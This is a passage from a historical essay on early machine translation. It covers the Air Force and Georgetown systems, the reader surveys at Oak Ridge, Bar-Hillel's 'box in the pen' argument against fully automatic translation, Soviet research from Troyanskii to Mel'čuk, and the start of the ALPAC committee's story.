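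The whole process took 109 days on average, or 44 for an urgent document. Almost none of this was computing time. The National Academy of Sciences committee blamed post-editing, production and the queues that formed because each document had to pass through so many operations in turn. It did not say how many days each stage took. In the study, recomposition accounted for 40 per cent of the cost, post-editing for 31 per cent and input for 11 per cent. These shares show where the labour was but not where the time went, because a document can wait in a queue for weeks at almost no cost.

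Outside contractors, who translated without the machine, usually took 65 days plus 1.3 days for every 1,000 words. They would have finished a 10,000-word article in 78 days, a month sooner than the machine service's average of 109 days. Only a text of about 34,000 words or more would have taken them that long. The comparison is rough, because the average length of the machine-translated documents is unknown, and the division could put urgent work through the machine in less time than contractors usually needed. A faster computer could have saved only an hour or two on a typical article, so to save weeks the division would have had to shorten the queues or give readers the uncorrected text.

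The Air Force replaced the Mark II in 1970 with another machine translation system, Systran, so it evidently still wanted the service. It is harder to judge how much its readers valued the translations, because the division supplied them free within certain areas.

### Georgetown's rival methods

The Georgetown group researched programs and grammar, and used ordinary computers. The Central Intelligence Agency funded the work until 1963, with Dostert as director. Dostert wanted to do without human editors. *Computerized Russian Translation at ORNL* (Jordan, Brown and Hutton, 1977) reports that he proposed to code every dictionary entry with the ways the word is used, and to have the program search the surrounding words for clues. Members of the project developed several competing methods of doing this. The paper describes two as the most successful, including one by its co-author A. F. R.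 Brown.

The other was Michael Zarechnak's "general analysis", which worked through each sentence in levels. The program first identified words and idioms. It then grouped words that belonged together, such as an adjective and the noun it agrees with, and after that looked for larger relations such as subject and predicate. Brown worked "sentence by sentence", starting with a small set of words and procedures and adding more as new sentences required them. He aimed to eventually handle any sentence. Zarechnak's program was the first to pass a test. Brown's lasting contribution was a programming language in which linguists could write their own rules, and the final system combined this language with Zarechnak's analysis.

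In this system, each dictionary entry could contain instructions as well as a translation. The program looked up all the words of a sentence, pooled their instructions and carried them out in order of priority. For example, *po krainei mere* means "at least", but literally "according to extreme measure". The entry for *krain-* contained an instruction to check whether the next word was *mere* and the previous one *po*. If both were there, the program deleted two of the three words and replaced the third with "at least". Instructions could search the whole sentence, whereas the Air Force program was limited to a few words on each side.

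In 1962 the project tried to produce usable translations. The National Academy of Sciences reported that the project had to resort to post-editing, and that the corrected translations took slightly longer and cost more than human translations. This counted against Dostert's hope of doing without editors. The project's funding ended in 1963.

### Raw output at Ispra and Oak Ridge

The system stayed in use after the project ended. Euratom, the European nuclear energy organisation, installed it at its research centre in Ispra, Italy. In 1964 Dostert gave a copy to the US Atomic Energy Commission's Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee so that scientists there could test it on a large scale. They kept using it for more than a decade, translating many thousands of pages.

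Martha Gerrard, who ran the Oak Ridge service, described it at a Washington meeting recorded in *FBIS Seminar on Machine Translation* (Hays and Mathias, 1976). A ten-page article took three or four hours to punch on cards and a few minutes to translate. Gerrard spent perhaps half an hour editing, some of it before the computer run. She might mark the A in "Vitamin A" because the program would otherwise read it as the Russian word for "and". In a biology article, she could tell the program to change "floor" to "sex", since Russian *pol* means both. A scientist could have the translation the day after asking for it.

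This was the time the service could achieve, not a measured average, but it was still far shorter than 109 days. Oak Ridge saved the time by leaving out most of the work that followed the computer run in Ohio. Scientists who knew the subject corrected the errors in their heads as they read.

Gerrard said that the computer had met about 75 per cent of the research scientists' needs for Russian translation before the laboratory changed computers and suspended the service. Most of the rest was unsuitable for typing because it was full of equations or the copy was poor. The card punchers knew no Russian, so they could only guess at a blurred letter that a translator would have recognised from the word. The program itself hardly improved. Zarechnak told the same meeting that the quality had not changed since 1964.

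### What the readers said

Bozena Dostert surveyed readers at Oak Ridge and Ispra, received 58 responses and published the results in 1973. Van Slype's *Critical Study of Methods for Evaluating the Quality of Machine Translation* (1979) lists many of the questions. Readers rated the quality as good, acceptable or poor. They estimated what percentage of sentences was incomprehensible and how much longer the translations took to read than a text in their own language. They also said whether they had needed a human translation afterwards, and whether distorted passages had led them to misinterpret anything.

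Jordan and colleagues report that about 92 per cent of respondents called the quality good or acceptable, and that 96 per cent had recommended machine translation to colleagues or would do so. If a human translation took three times as long to arrive, 87 per cent preferred the machine translation. Respondents considered knowledge of the subject very important for understanding the text, and thought that better vocabulary would help them much more than better syntax.

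Gerrard told the Washington meeting that 87 per cent of readers had "even expressed a preference" for machine translation over human translation, but did not mention that this preference was conditional on the difference in waiting time. Without that condition, the figure would mean that most readers liked the machine's English better, which nobody had shown.

Readers probably accepted text that reviewers called poor mainly because it came quickly. By 1976, machine translation cost Oak Ridge about the same as human translation, three dollars per hundred words. François Kertesz, who supervised the service for many years, had argued in 1964 that awkward wording might be a minor drawback if the translation came immediately instead of after days or weeks. He thought only the person who needed the information could decide whether it was.

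The readers' expertise also helped, as Richens had noticed in the 1940s. A chemist who already knows what a reaction should produce can often understand a sentence despite a wrong word. Gerrard described a scientist who was disturbed to find "descendents" where his field uses "progeny". She explained that the dictionary gave the most general meaning, and he sent her another article.

Translators and readers also have different standards. In *Practice makes less imperfect*, Lawson (1989) recalled her study of machine-translated patents from ten years earlier. As a translator, she thought the quality very low, but the patent attorneys and research chemists who judged it for her were more lenient. She thought both were right, because a translator has to satisfy unknown readers with many different purposes, while a reader knows what the text is for and may need only part of it.

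The survey is good evidence that some scientists found raw output useful. They had used it for years, and at Oak Ridge the service billed them for each translation. Lawson warned that judges may be too enthusiastic because they are surprised that a machine can produce anything helpful, but surprise is less likely to explain the opinions of such experienced users.

The survey questioned users, and scientists who disliked the output had less reason to remain users, so it cannot show how many scientists in general would have been satisfied. Gerrard mentioned a few "die-hards" at Oak Ridge who insisted on human translation. Her remark also suggests that scientists got the computer's translation unless they objected, so the 75 per cent does not purely measure preference. Combining "good" with "acceptable" also hides how many readers were only just satisfied. Bozena Dostert was not a detached observer,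 because she had worked on improving the system's output at Ispra. She described research based on nine months there in Henisz-Dostert (1967), in *Experimental Machine Translation*.

The survey is weakest on the accuracy of the translations. Readers could report sentences that made no sense, but anyone who did not check the Russian would usually miss a mistranslation that made sense. Bar-Hillel had warned of this danger in 1952. When readers were asked whether distortions had misled them, they could count only the mistakes they had later discovered.

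## Bar-Hillel's argument against fully automatic high-quality translation

In October and November 1958, five years after leaving MIT, Bar-Hillel toured the American research groups with support from the US Office of Naval Research. He circulated his findings in February 1959 as *Report on the State of Machine Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1959) and published an expanded version, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960). He attacked the field's main aim, which he called fully automatic high-quality translation, and counted convincing mistranslations among its dangers. The term meant machine translation as good as the work of an average qualified translator, with no human help. This standard allowed for some errors, since translators make mistakes too.

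### A tour of the research groups

Bar-Hillel estimated that at the time of the 1952 conference the equivalent of about three people worked full time on machine translation, at a cost of some $10,000 a year. By the end of 1958 there were between 200 and 250, and they spent about $3 million a year, half of it in the United States. He visited almost every major American group except Reifler's in Seattle and talked to members of the two British groups. For the Soviet Union he relied on translated papers and on reports by Anthony Oettinger of Harvard, who had been there that summer.

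Most groups had accepted, some very reluctantly, that they would not achieve fully automatic, high-quality translation soon, but many still worked towards it. Bar-Hillel thought early success had misled them. They had solved many problems quickly, but these were the easiest ones. Expert readers could also make sense of crude output, which made proper translation seem close.

The boldest claim came from Ariadne Lukjanow's subgroup at Georgetown, one of four under Dostert, which said its program could translate Russian chemical texts well without human help. Lukjanow had sorted the words in a collection of such texts into about 300 classes of meaning. Bar-Hillel saw only two ways to test the claim. An outsider could choose a large and varied body of texts and compare the output with a qualified translator's version, or the subgroup could publish the whole program so that others could look for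 sentences it would get wrong. The subgroup had done neither. At a recent demonstration, the machine had mostly translated texts whose vocabulary and sentence structure the subgroup had already worked through. When only the vocabulary had been prepared, some of the output was ungrammatical, and someone who compared it with the Russian found one or two serious errors. Bar-Hillel relied on other people's accounts of the demonstration, because he had not attended and knew little Russian. In April 1959 a newspaper quoted Lukjanow as saying that a trial on a "completely random article" had made machine translation "an accomplished fact", and Bar-Hillel wanted to see the full report of that trial.

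Oettinger's group at Harvard, which had spent years on word-for-word translation and had actual figures, was more cautious. Its program produced about 25 words a minute on a UNIVAC II, roughly six times a good translator's speed, but the computer's time cost a hundred times as much as the translator's. A word of raw output therefore cost about 17 times as much as a word of finished translation. Even with a faster computer and the Air Force's glass disc, the group expected raw output to cost slightly more than human translation.

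Bar-Hillel was harder on the Cambridge Language Research Unit in England, directed by Margaret Masterman. Its members wanted to translate through an artificial intermediate language, an idea similar to Weaver's common basement. A popular argument for this approach was that it required fewer programs. Translating directly between ten languages in every direction takes 90 programs (10 × 9), whereas translating into and out of an intermediate language takes only 20. Bar-Hillel pointed out that using one of the ten languages as the intermediate reduces the number to 18, so the saving was no reason to invent a language.

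He also gave up on his own cancelling method of 1952, which he now believed worked only for simple sentences. The linguist Noam Chomsky had persuaded him that more complex sentences are best described as simple ones that have undergone a series of changes. For example, "Paul thought this" and "John slept soundly" are joined to make "Paul thought that John slept soundly", and dropping "that" gives "Paul thought John slept soundly". To analyse such a sentence, a program would have to work backwards through the changes, and no linguist had a complete list of them for any language. This was a serious obstacle, but Bar-Hillel's best-known argument does not depend on it, because there he assumed that the machine had all the grammar it could need.

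### The box in the pen

Bar-Hillel's example is a children's story of four short sentences. Little John has been looking for his toy box and finally finds it. The third sentence is "The box was in the pen", and in the fourth John is very happy. Bar-Hillel assumed for simplicity that "pen" has only two meanings, a writing instrument and an enclosure where small children play. A translator has to choose between them unless the target language has one word for both. Anyone who knows English chooses the playpen, usually without noticing the choice.

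Bar-Hillel explained that readers know the sizes of things, so they know that a toy box fits into a playpen but not into a writing pen. The story does not mention this, and no dictionary or program of the time contained it.

A programmer could add a rule that "pen" means a playpen when it follows "in the", but that rule would fail on "The ink was in the pen". Bar-Hillel dismissed such repairs as arbitrary because the next example would break them. Looking for related words nearby was not enough either. The word "inkstand" correctly suggests a writing pen in "The pen was in the inkstand", but wrongly suggests one in "The inkstand was in the pen". Grammar can show which object is inside the other, but choosing the right meaning also requires knowing how big inkstands are.

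Bar-Hillel also used this argument to answer Weaver, who had argued that enough of the surrounding words would settle the meaning of an ambiguous word. Bar-Hillel agreed that this was true for an intelligent reader, who uses knowledge that isn't in the text. But a machine without that knowledge could store the whole book and still be unable to determine which sense of "pen" the writer meant.

When Bar-Hillel tried the example on colleagues, they first asked why the machine should not have the knowledge too. He replied that it would then need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". The number of facts that people know is, in a sense, infinite. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine and so on. People infer such facts rather than storing them all, and Bar-Hillel knew of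 no serious proposal for making a machine draw these inferences when a person would.

Bar-Hillel also warned against judging progress by the number of possibilities a program had eliminated. A 20-word Russian sentence might start with tens of thousands of possible English versions. A program that settled sixteen of the words and left three choices for each of the other four would reduce these to 3⁴ = 81, but the four remaining words would be the difficult ones. He thought no existing method could safely leave fewer than five or six words undecided in an average sentence from a Russian scientific article.

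### How much the argument proves

Bar-Hillel called this argument "an almost full-fledged demonstration" that fully automatic high-quality translation was unattainable, not only in the near future but altogether. Part of the argument was observation. Readers take "pen" to mean a playpen, and no program of 1959 had the knowledge to make that choice. His view that readers rely on the sizes of things is an explanation, but it is hard to avoid when the same words in a different order need a different translation. His claim that no "imaginable" program could make the choice was a prediction.

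The example of the chairs gives the prediction little support. Nobody could type in every fact, but this would be unnecessary because all the rest follow from one stored fact and some arithmetic. Bar-Hillel conceded that a machine might conceivably make such inferences. His remaining evidence was that nobody had yet proposed a good way to do it, which fairly described research in 1959 but did not rule out finding a way later.

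Bar-Hillel sometimes put the prediction less strongly. In the 1959 version, he wrote that the aim was unattainable unless someone could give machines "quasi-human intelligence, knowledge and knowledgeability". In his 1960 comments on the MIT group, he added that machines unable to learn would never consistently produce high-quality translations. He expected the group to end up studying machines that could learn, but he left such machines out of his survey as too speculative. In these passages he described what a translation machine would need, but did not rule out that somebody might build one.

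Bar-Hillel was willing to assume that sentences like the one about the box are rare in some scientific writing, and that a whole article might contain none. But he insisted that as long as they sometimes occur, anyone who promises a qualified translator's quality must employ an editor. This standard raises another difficulty, because qualified translators also make mistakes for lack of knowledge. The Joint Publications Research Service, a US government service that supplied cheap human translations, had sent out a list of Soviet papers in which Gödel's theorem became "Hegel's theorem" and set theory became number theory. Bar-Hillel, a logician, puzzled over the second mistake for hours before concluding that the translator knew Russian very well but little modern logic.

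These mistakes support his view that translation requires knowledge of the subject. They also weaken the argument for an editor, because he considered the service's translations quite good in general. If sentences like the one about the box are rare enough, a machine could mistranslate all of them and still make no more mistakes than an average translator. The argument therefore needed an estimate of how common such sentences are, and Bar-Hillel admitted that he had none.

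### A partnership with an editor

Bar-Hillel wanted work on machine translation to continue, but he wanted its sponsors to give up either full automation or high quality. He thought the machine could work alone when a rough version was enough, but that a person should finish the job when quality mattered. Researchers should then look for the cheapest way to divide the work between the two. Some of the answers might be very simple. For example, it was complicated to program a machine to distinguish a full stop that ends a sentence from one that marks an abbreviation, but a typist who barely knew the source language could mark the difference while copying the text.

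Bar-Hillel strongly opposed a common compromise, aiming for smooth output that was right about "95%" of the time, a figure that was a slogan rather than a measurement. A program could produce smooth output by always printing an ambiguous word's most frequent translation, but readers would have little to warn them of the wrong choices and might act on them. He still preferred a machine that printed the alternatives whenever it could not decide. An editor who saw "writing pen/playpen" could choose correctly even without knowing the source language.

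The plan depended on costs. Bar-Hillel put the price of human translation from Russian at one to three cents a word. Typing the Russian for the machine might cost half a cent a word, and he thought editing was unlikely to cost less than half as much as translating in the near future. At the lowest price, typing and editing would use up the whole cent and leave nothing for the computer. He therefore wanted a machine that could read print, which might cost a twentieth of a cent a word. With such a machine and pooled research, he expected translation centres to compete with human translators within three to five years, after a short period of subsidy.

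A machine that could read print would have saved less than Bar-Hillel expected, because typing was a small part of the cost of the Air Force's post-edited service. He had also doubted that scientists would accept translations below the usual human standard, but many at Oak Ridge did.

Few researchers took Bar-Hillel's advice. Hutchins, in *Reflections on the History and Present State of Machine Translation*, writes that most continued to treat human editing as temporary and gave almost no serious thought to using imperfect output economically. Hutchins also writes that professional translators usually did the editing and disliked revising a machine's poor work, a problem Bar-Hillel had overlooked.

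### Masterman's reply and Yngve's "semantic barrier"

Masterman (1959) replied within the year. She looked for what Bar-Hillel's sentence about the pen and two of his other examples had in common, which was a sensible way to avoid inventing a separate trick for each. She maintained that fully automatic translation could be "reasonably idiomatic". They disagreed less than it might seem, because this was a lower standard than his and he had never denied that a machine could produce lower-quality translations by itself.

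The most important reply came from Yngve, whose group at MIT still aimed for full automation. Yngve (1964), in *Implications of Mechanical Translation Research*, described a three-stage scheme. One program would work out the grammatical structure of a sentence, another would convert it into a structure for the target language, and a third would produce the new sentence. Keeping the structure of one Arabic sentence gives "The town pleases the boy", and the program has to swap subject and object to get the more natural "The boy likes the town". The group knew how to do this but had not yet programmed it.

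Yngve remarked that expectations had almost reversed. Researchers had at first hoped to convey the meaning and thought that correct grammar and style would be too difficult. Now they expected to manage the grammar and some of the style but were very worried about the meaning, an obstacle he called the "semantic barrier". Grammatical analysis left too many ambiguities, and he concluded that translations would be adequate only when the machine could "understand" the text. He stressed that he meant the word literally. People leave out whatever they think their listeners already know. On a walk with his wife, Yngve could convey with one word what he would need several paragraphs to explain to a stranger. The missing knowledge was therefore a problem for much more than a few ambiguous words like "pen".

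Yngve agreed with Bar-Hillel up to this point but, unlike him, thought researchers should try to cross the barrier. Many had given up, he wrote, but some were "pressing forward undaunted". One of them was Jared Darlington at MIT, who had written programs that translated English arguments into symbolic logic so that another program could test their validity. These programs could handle "All circles are figures. Therefore all who draw circles draw figures" as written, but Darlington had to reword a longer argument by hand.

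This was a start on mechanical inference, but the programs reasoned only from premises stated in the text. The story about John does not state that a toy box is bigger than a writing pen. Weaver's argument from logic also failed to account for premises that a text leaves unstated.

In a letter to John Pierce, the chairman of ALPAC, Yngve agreed that machine translation was useless at the time without post-editing, and that with post-editing it was slow and probably uneconomical. But he was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible and, because computers were improving so fast, economical too. It required basic knowledge that nobody yet had, and he thought it was "anybody's guess" how soon researchers would acquire it. He was more hopeful than Bar-Hillel about full automation and less hopeful about machine translation with post-editing. In 1966 ALPAC came to a similar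 view of the immediate prospects.

### Later replies and present-day systems

Later writers mostly accepted that translation requires knowledge of the world but questioned whether this made the aim impossible. Wilks (1978), who worked on giving computers such knowledge, found Bar-Hillel persuasive on the need for it but wrote that he had proved the impossibility only "as he thought". In *Semantics and World Knowledge in MT* (Wilks, 1976), Wilks had already argued that the problem was more common than Bar-Hillel claimed. He used simple paragraphs from recent newspapers to argue that even the easiest real texts require inference, knowledge and rules for preferring one reading to another. If he was right, Bar-Hillel's argument for an editor was stronger than Bar-Hillel knew, at least until someone could program these things.

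Macklovitch (1995) pointed out that a list of sizes would not be enough. The machine must also reason with it, for example by inferring that an object inside another must be the smaller of the two. This makes the task harder than compiling an encyclopedia, but it also means that one general rule can cover boxes, inkstands and many other objects.

Locke (1975) suggested that the computer might not have to understand the text, because the reader has a brain. That is often true, as the readers at Oak Ridge found, but it is less true of Bar-Hillel's example, "The box was in the pen." A French reader who is told that the box was in a *stylo*, a writing pen, can see that something is wrong, but cannot easily guess "playpen" without knowing that English uses one word for both. The reader could more easily find the right meaning if the machine printed both, as Bar-Hillel had recommended.

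Large language models, the general-purpose text systems of the 2020s, ordinarily interpret "pen" as a playpen. This example is a poor test because it has been in print with its answer since 1960, and the models may have learned the answer from there. New pairs of sentences like the two about the inkstand are a better test, since a system that relied only on associations between words would get one of each pair wrong. But the models routinely resolve such ambiguities in new texts, without anyone having written a universal encyclopedia for them. They learned from enormous amounts of text, in which people constantly mention which things go inside others.

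Bar-Hillel was therefore wrong that no imaginable program could choose the right meaning of "pen". His claim that the choice requires knowledge of the world still holds, because the models acquired a great deal of such knowledge in training. They also learn, as he said a good translation machine would have to. Whether their translations need an editor depends on how often they make serious mistakes over whole documents, compared with a qualified translator.

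## Machine translation in the Soviet Union

When Bar-Hillel made his survey in 1958, Soviet research on machine translation was growing quickly. *Historical sketch of machine translation in Eastern and Central Europe* (Hutchins, 2013) reports that 340 people from 79 institutions attended a conference in Moscow that year. Bar-Hillel counted fewer full-time researchers than that in the whole world, so many of those attending must have worked on translation part-time or come out of curiosity. *Szkic historii lingwistyki matematycznej w Rosji i ZSRR* (Urban, 2016) repeats an American visitor's estimate that the Soviet Union had more machine translation researchers than all other countries together.

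### Troyanskii's translating machine

The Soviet groups had a forerunner they did not know about when they started. In September 1933 Petr Troyanskii, a teacher from a railway worker's family, applied for a patent on a machine for "selecting and typing words" in translation. The patent office classified it as a method of typesetting. *Two precursors of machine translation* (Hutchins, 2004) describes a sloping desk and a wide belt with a dictionary in parallel columns for six languages. An operator moved the belt until the translation of a word appeared in an opening, then typed a code for the word's grammatical role. A camera photographed the translation and the code together onto a tape.

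The codes were the most original part. Troyanskii took them from the endings of Esperanto, a constructed international language, in which *-o* marks a noun, *-as* a verb in the present tense and *-ojn* a plural noun that is the object of a verb. In a paper of 1947 he showed how they would work on the French for "The party perishes if it begins to hide its mistakes":

| French original | A person who knows French adds codes | The machine replaces the words | A person who knows Russian adds endings |
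|---|---|---|---|
| le parti | parti-o | partija-o | partija |
| périt | périr-as | pogibat'-as | pogibaet |
| s' | si | esli | esli |
| il | il | on | ona |
| commence | commencer-as | načinat'-as | načinaet |
| à cacher | cacher-i | skryvat'-i | skryvat' |
| ses | son-ajn | svoi-ajn | svoi |
| erreurs | erreur-ojn | ošibka-ojn | ošibki |

In Troyanskii's method, one person works on the text before the machine and another works on it afterwards, and neither needs to know the other's language. His codes did not account for differences in grammatical gender between languages. In a translation from French into Russian, the machine's version has *on*, "he", because *parti* is masculine in French, and the second person has to change it to *ona*, "she", because *partija* is feminine in Russian. Reifler's first scheme of 1950 also had people working on the text before and after the machine. Troyanskii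 claimed that his method could cut the cost of translation to one per cent, but gave no proof.

Troyanskii asked the Academy of Sciences for help in 1939. In July 1944 a meeting of linguists and engineers there concluded that mechanical translation was impossible because of synonyms and nuances of meaning. By then Troyanskii had replaced the Esperanto endings with numbers, because Stalin's government had imprisoned or executed many Esperantists. He died in 1950, and nobody ever built the machine.

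### News from New York

Soviet research began with the news of the 1954 demonstration, which came as the political climate was becoming more favorable. Under Stalin, officials had condemned cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, as a bourgeois science. *Очерки истории информатики в России* (Pospelov and Fet 1998), a collection of essays and memoirs, reports that libraries kept Wiener's book on it in closed collections. *First Steps of Language Engineering in the USSR* (Pevzner 2001) dates the field's "rehabilitation" to 1954, the year after Stalin's death. In October 1954 the mathematician Aleksei Lyapunov read about the demonstration in a journal of abstracts and decided to start a group at the Steklov Mathematical Institute in Moscow. Dmitrii Panov formed another at a Moscow computing institute, and Nikolai Andreev a third at Leningrad State University.

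Panov's group was the first to run a program. Hutchins writes in one place that it was working by late 1954, but according to the group's own reports, work began in January 1955 (Mukhin, *An Experiment of the Machine Translation of Languages*, 1956) and the first trials took place on the BESM computer at the end of that year (Panov, 1960). The program translated English into Russian and resembled Georgetown's, with some added analysis of word endings.

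Its linguist, Izabella Bel'skaya, had a dictionary of 2,000 words by 1959. She had started with applied mathematics but also published translations from Galsworthy and Poe. She argued that a machine could translate any kind of text, even Wordsworth's poetry, if someone could find the rules of its language and state them formally. Meeting that condition was the difficult part, as it was in Weaver's argument from logic.

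Oettinger (1958) thought the group's principles sound "but not earth-shaking". Tat'jana Mološnaja, who worked for Lyapunov, wrote in her memoir for *Early years in machine translation* (Hutchins, 2000) that Panov's group "were publicly exposed, and their results recognized as false". She belonged to a rival group, but Vladimir Uspensky, a mathematician who saw the work begin, also considered Panov's approach unsuccessful. According to Urban, Uspensky blamed its isolation from linguists. Bel'skaya died in 1964, and a new director with no interest in translation moved the institute to other work.

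### From French to Russian

Lyapunov recruited Olga Kulagina, a mathematician, and Igor Mel'čuk, a linguist who had a post elsewhere and worked for him without pay. They began in December 1954 and early in 1956 had a program ready to test on the Strela computer. They chose to translate French mathematical texts, which have a small vocabulary and many set phrases.

The program first looked up the words of a French sentence. The dictionary listed most nouns and adjectives by their stems, and gave an irregular verb several stems, such as *fais* and *fasse* for *faire*, "to do". It also contained phrases, some of which the program treated as single units. The program could also recognise a phrase whose parts were separated, which helps with *mettre en doute*, "to call into question", whose object can come in the middle.

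The program then went through the sentence several times, each time collecting the grammatical information needed to choose Russian equivalents for one class of words, such as verbs or prepositions. The last stage added Russian endings. Garvin had turned Russian case endings into English prepositions, but Kulagina and Mel'čuk had to supply cases that French nouns do not show. Translating *le long de la courbe*, "along the curve", as *vdol' krivoi* requires the information that Russian *vdol'*, "along", takes the genitive. Kulagina later found that she could reduce the program's many procedures to 17 elementary operations, such as checking a word's grammatical features, marking it or deleting it.

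Lyapunov regarded translation as one of many problems of recoding information, an idea close to Weaver's. He pointed out that a program analyzing a text has to cope with whatever the author wrote, however ambiguous, but can choose the simplest correct wording when it produces the translation. Having many ways to express a thought therefore helps at that stage.

Mološnaja found that the French method did not suit English, which has few endings, and based her English-Russian rules on the order and combination of words. Other Soviet groups adopted her analysis, but the poor results of machine translation disappointed her and she turned increasingly to linguistics.

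Kulagina continued her work and in 1967 began a second French-Russian system. It built a tree for each sentence to show which word depended on which, using about 60 kinds of link. If a sentence had several plausible trees, the program kept the most likely ones and produced a Russian translation from each. In 1974 and 1975 experts judged its translations of some 1,500 sentences from mathematical texts for comprehensibility and adequacy, and rated about two-thirds as good. The sample was fairly large but covered only a narrow subject.

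### From an intermediate language to meaning and text

After the first French system, Mel'čuk worked out rules for translating Hungarian into Russian. He never had them programmed, because he decided that translation needed a much deeper analysis and a representation that did not depend on either language.

Andreev had a similar aim in Leningrad, but he wanted an intermediate language with its own words and grammar. He designed it by a kind of weighted vote, in which Chinese, Hindi, English and Russian counted for more than languages such as Arabic and Swahili. The vote put the adjective before the noun, for example. His group wrote translation rules for more than a dozen languages. In the early 1960s, its Indonesian-Russian system failed a test on a randomly chosen newspaper text, which was much more demanding than Georgetown's test on prepared sentences.

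Mel'čuk replaced the intermediate language with a set of relations between words, which he called lexical functions. One of them links a noun to the verb for creating what the noun names. In English, this same function gives "lay" for "foundations" and "pitch" for "camp".

Suppose the input is "The soldiers pitched camp". The analysis replaces "pitched" with the relation "bring into existence", applied to "camp" in the past tense. The program then looks up the Russian noun *lager'*, "camp", finds the verb *razbit'* listed under that relation, and produces *Soldaty razbili lager'*. *Razbit'* usually means "to break", so a word-for-word program translating the Russian sentence into English could print "Soldiers broke camp", which means they packed up and left. Bar-Hillel had warned about this kind of sensible but wrong translation.

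With Alexander Zholkovsky and others, Mel'čuk developed this into a general theory of how speakers get from meaning to text and back. At the deepest level, a network represents the meaning of a sentence. At further levels, the network becomes trees of grammatical relations, then a row of words with their endings, and finally sounds. A translation program would work down through the levels of one language to the meaning and up through those of the other, much as Weaver's translator went down one tower and up the next.

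The theory needed a dictionary that listed, for every noun, the verbs and adjectives that go with it in each relation. More than 20 people worked on one for Russian in the 1960s and 1970s. Critics called the theory impractical for machine translation, and Mel'čuk admitted in his memoir that "I was never really interested in practical MT as such". But his colleague Jurij Apresjan later used the theory to build a working system, ETAP.

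### Programs without computers

Hutchins thinks that Soviet researchers concentrated on theory mainly because they had so little access to computers. In a memoir that Pospelov and Fet reprinted, Zholkovsky describes visiting a computing centre in Tbilisi and meeting a laboratory assistant who had been there for two years. She had learned Mel'čuk's procedure for analysing Russian sentences and was testing it by hand. She had worked through 60 sentences so far.

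The Georgetown group had far more equipment. In Vasconcellos's *Panel*, a 1997 collection of pioneers' recollections, Peter Toma recalls that the Pentagon let the group use its IBM 705 free at weekends. Roger Heller describes a centre in Frankfurt where about 40 people punched Russian texts onto some three million cards. Skansi, Mršić and Skelac (2019) maintain in *A Lost Croatian Cybernetic Machine Translation Program* that Soviet researchers had the latest computers too. That may be true of the groups that used BESM and Strela, but it does not match what Zholkovsky saw in Tbilisi.

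American agencies paid for research because they wanted Russian texts in English, whereas Lyapunov, a patron of the Soviet groups, valued translation as a way to find out which kinds of thinking people could automate. He persuaded several prominent linguists to overcome their distrust of computers, and his cybernetics journal published many of the main papers. This support gave theorists like Mel'čuk unusual freedom, but it did not produce a translation service they could show officials.

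### Did ALPAC end the Soviet work?

In *Machine Translation in the Former Soviet Union and in the New Russia*, Piotrowska, Piotrowski and colleagues (2001) call the 1966 ALPAC report "the main blow". They write that American opinion on science carried great authority with Soviet officials. When the American experts declared that high-quality automatic translation was not immediately feasible, the Academy and several ministries stopped funding work on it. Traditional linguists applauded, and most of the pioneers, including Andreev, left the field.

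Hutchins and Urban give much the same account, but both draw on Rajmund Piotrowski's recollections, so they add little independent support. None of them cites an official order that mentions ALPAC. Piotrowski was also an interested witness, since he led the Speech Statistics Group, a network of more practical researchers that absorbed Andreev's laboratory. In his memoir he also named another cause, writing that machine translation "became a coin of barter in the intrigues and rivalries" of Soviet institutions. He thought most groups could have survived in normal political conditions.

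The decline had probably started before the 1966 ALPAC report. Gordin (2020) notes in *The forgetting and rediscovery of Soviet machine translation* that historians usually describe Soviet work as a single boom from about 1955 to 1965. By then, Andreev's test had failed and no Moscow group had a practical product to demonstrate.

Some work continued after 1966. Kulagina began her second system in 1967. A patent institute had been using an English-Russian program since 1964, though its output needed a lot of post-editing. The KGB had its own well-funded laboratory. In 1974 the laboratory gave an English-Russian system to a new national translation centre. The centre put this system into operation in 1979 and an expanded version of Kulagina's in 1981, accepting low quality for readers who only needed the information.

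Hutchins writes that the ALPAC report had no repercussions in Czechoslovakia, but the authorities there still demanded practical systems instead of theory, and the Prague group turned to information retrieval for a time. Judging by this rough comparison, Soviet research would probably also have shrunk without ALPAC, though perhaps more slowly. If Soviet officials did follow the American report, their cuts are not independent evidence against machine translation. Andreev's failed test is better evidence because it came before the report.

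Some of the remaining theorists later lost their posts for political reasons. Apresjan lost his after he refused to endorse the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. In "Problems in Linguistics," the underground human-rights bulletin *A Chronicle of Current Events* (1976) records that Mel'čuk defended the dissidents Andrei Sakharov and Sergei Kovalyov in the *New York Times* that January. In March his institute met to decide whether to keep him. He lost his post and emigrated in 1977.

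### A forgotten programme

Gordin describes the Soviet and American efforts as open competitors and writes that the Soviet Union soon became prominent for the size and variety of its research. Historians have only recently begun to study this period and have focused mostly on the American side. Even at the time, Western researchers knew little about the Soviet work, because few could visit and those who did saw only what their hosts showed them.

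Soviet researchers had meanwhile rediscovered Troyanskii. Panov's book and a linguistics journal mentioned him in 1956, and in 1959 Panov, Bel'skaya and a colleague published his papers. Gordin traces the different uses people made of Troyanskii's machine. Bel'skaya, for example, pointed out similarities between his methods and those of the 1950s, which gave the field a Soviet precursor older than Weaver's memorandum. The editors did not mention that his codes came from Esperanto, and Hutchins assumes their reasons were political.

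Bar-Hillel called Troyanskii the "Charles Babbage of machine translation", after the Victorian inventor who designed a computer but never completed it. But no English translation of the papers appeared for four decades. In 1997 Andrew Booth and his wife Kathleen still thought it unlikely that a Soviet engineer had built a translating machine in the 1930s, because nobody then had a large enough dictionary. They were right that no such machine existed, but Troyanskii had patented the dictionary for one.

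## The ALPAC committee and its case that no machine was needed

The ALPAC report, which Piotrowski blamed for the Soviet cuts, was written to advise the Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Science Foundation. The three American agencies had paid for machine translation research for about ten years, and by 1964, according to Hutchins (2014), they were increasingly worried by its lack of progress. In October 1963 the foundation's director, Leland Haworth, had asked the National Academy of Sciences for an advisory committee. ALPAC first met in April 1964, and the Academy published the committee's report in November 1966.

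### Members and witnesses

The chairman, John Pierce, directed communications research at Bell Telephone Laboratories and had helped develop the first communications satellites. In *John R. Pierce* (1979), an interview about his life, he recalled that his university had no language requirement when he applied, and that he could not have met one. The members included John Carroll, a Harvard psychologist who specialised in measurement, and Alan Perlis, a computer scientist at the Carnegie Institute of Technology. The linguist Charles Hockett resigned in December 1964, and another linguist, Eric Hamp, replaced him.

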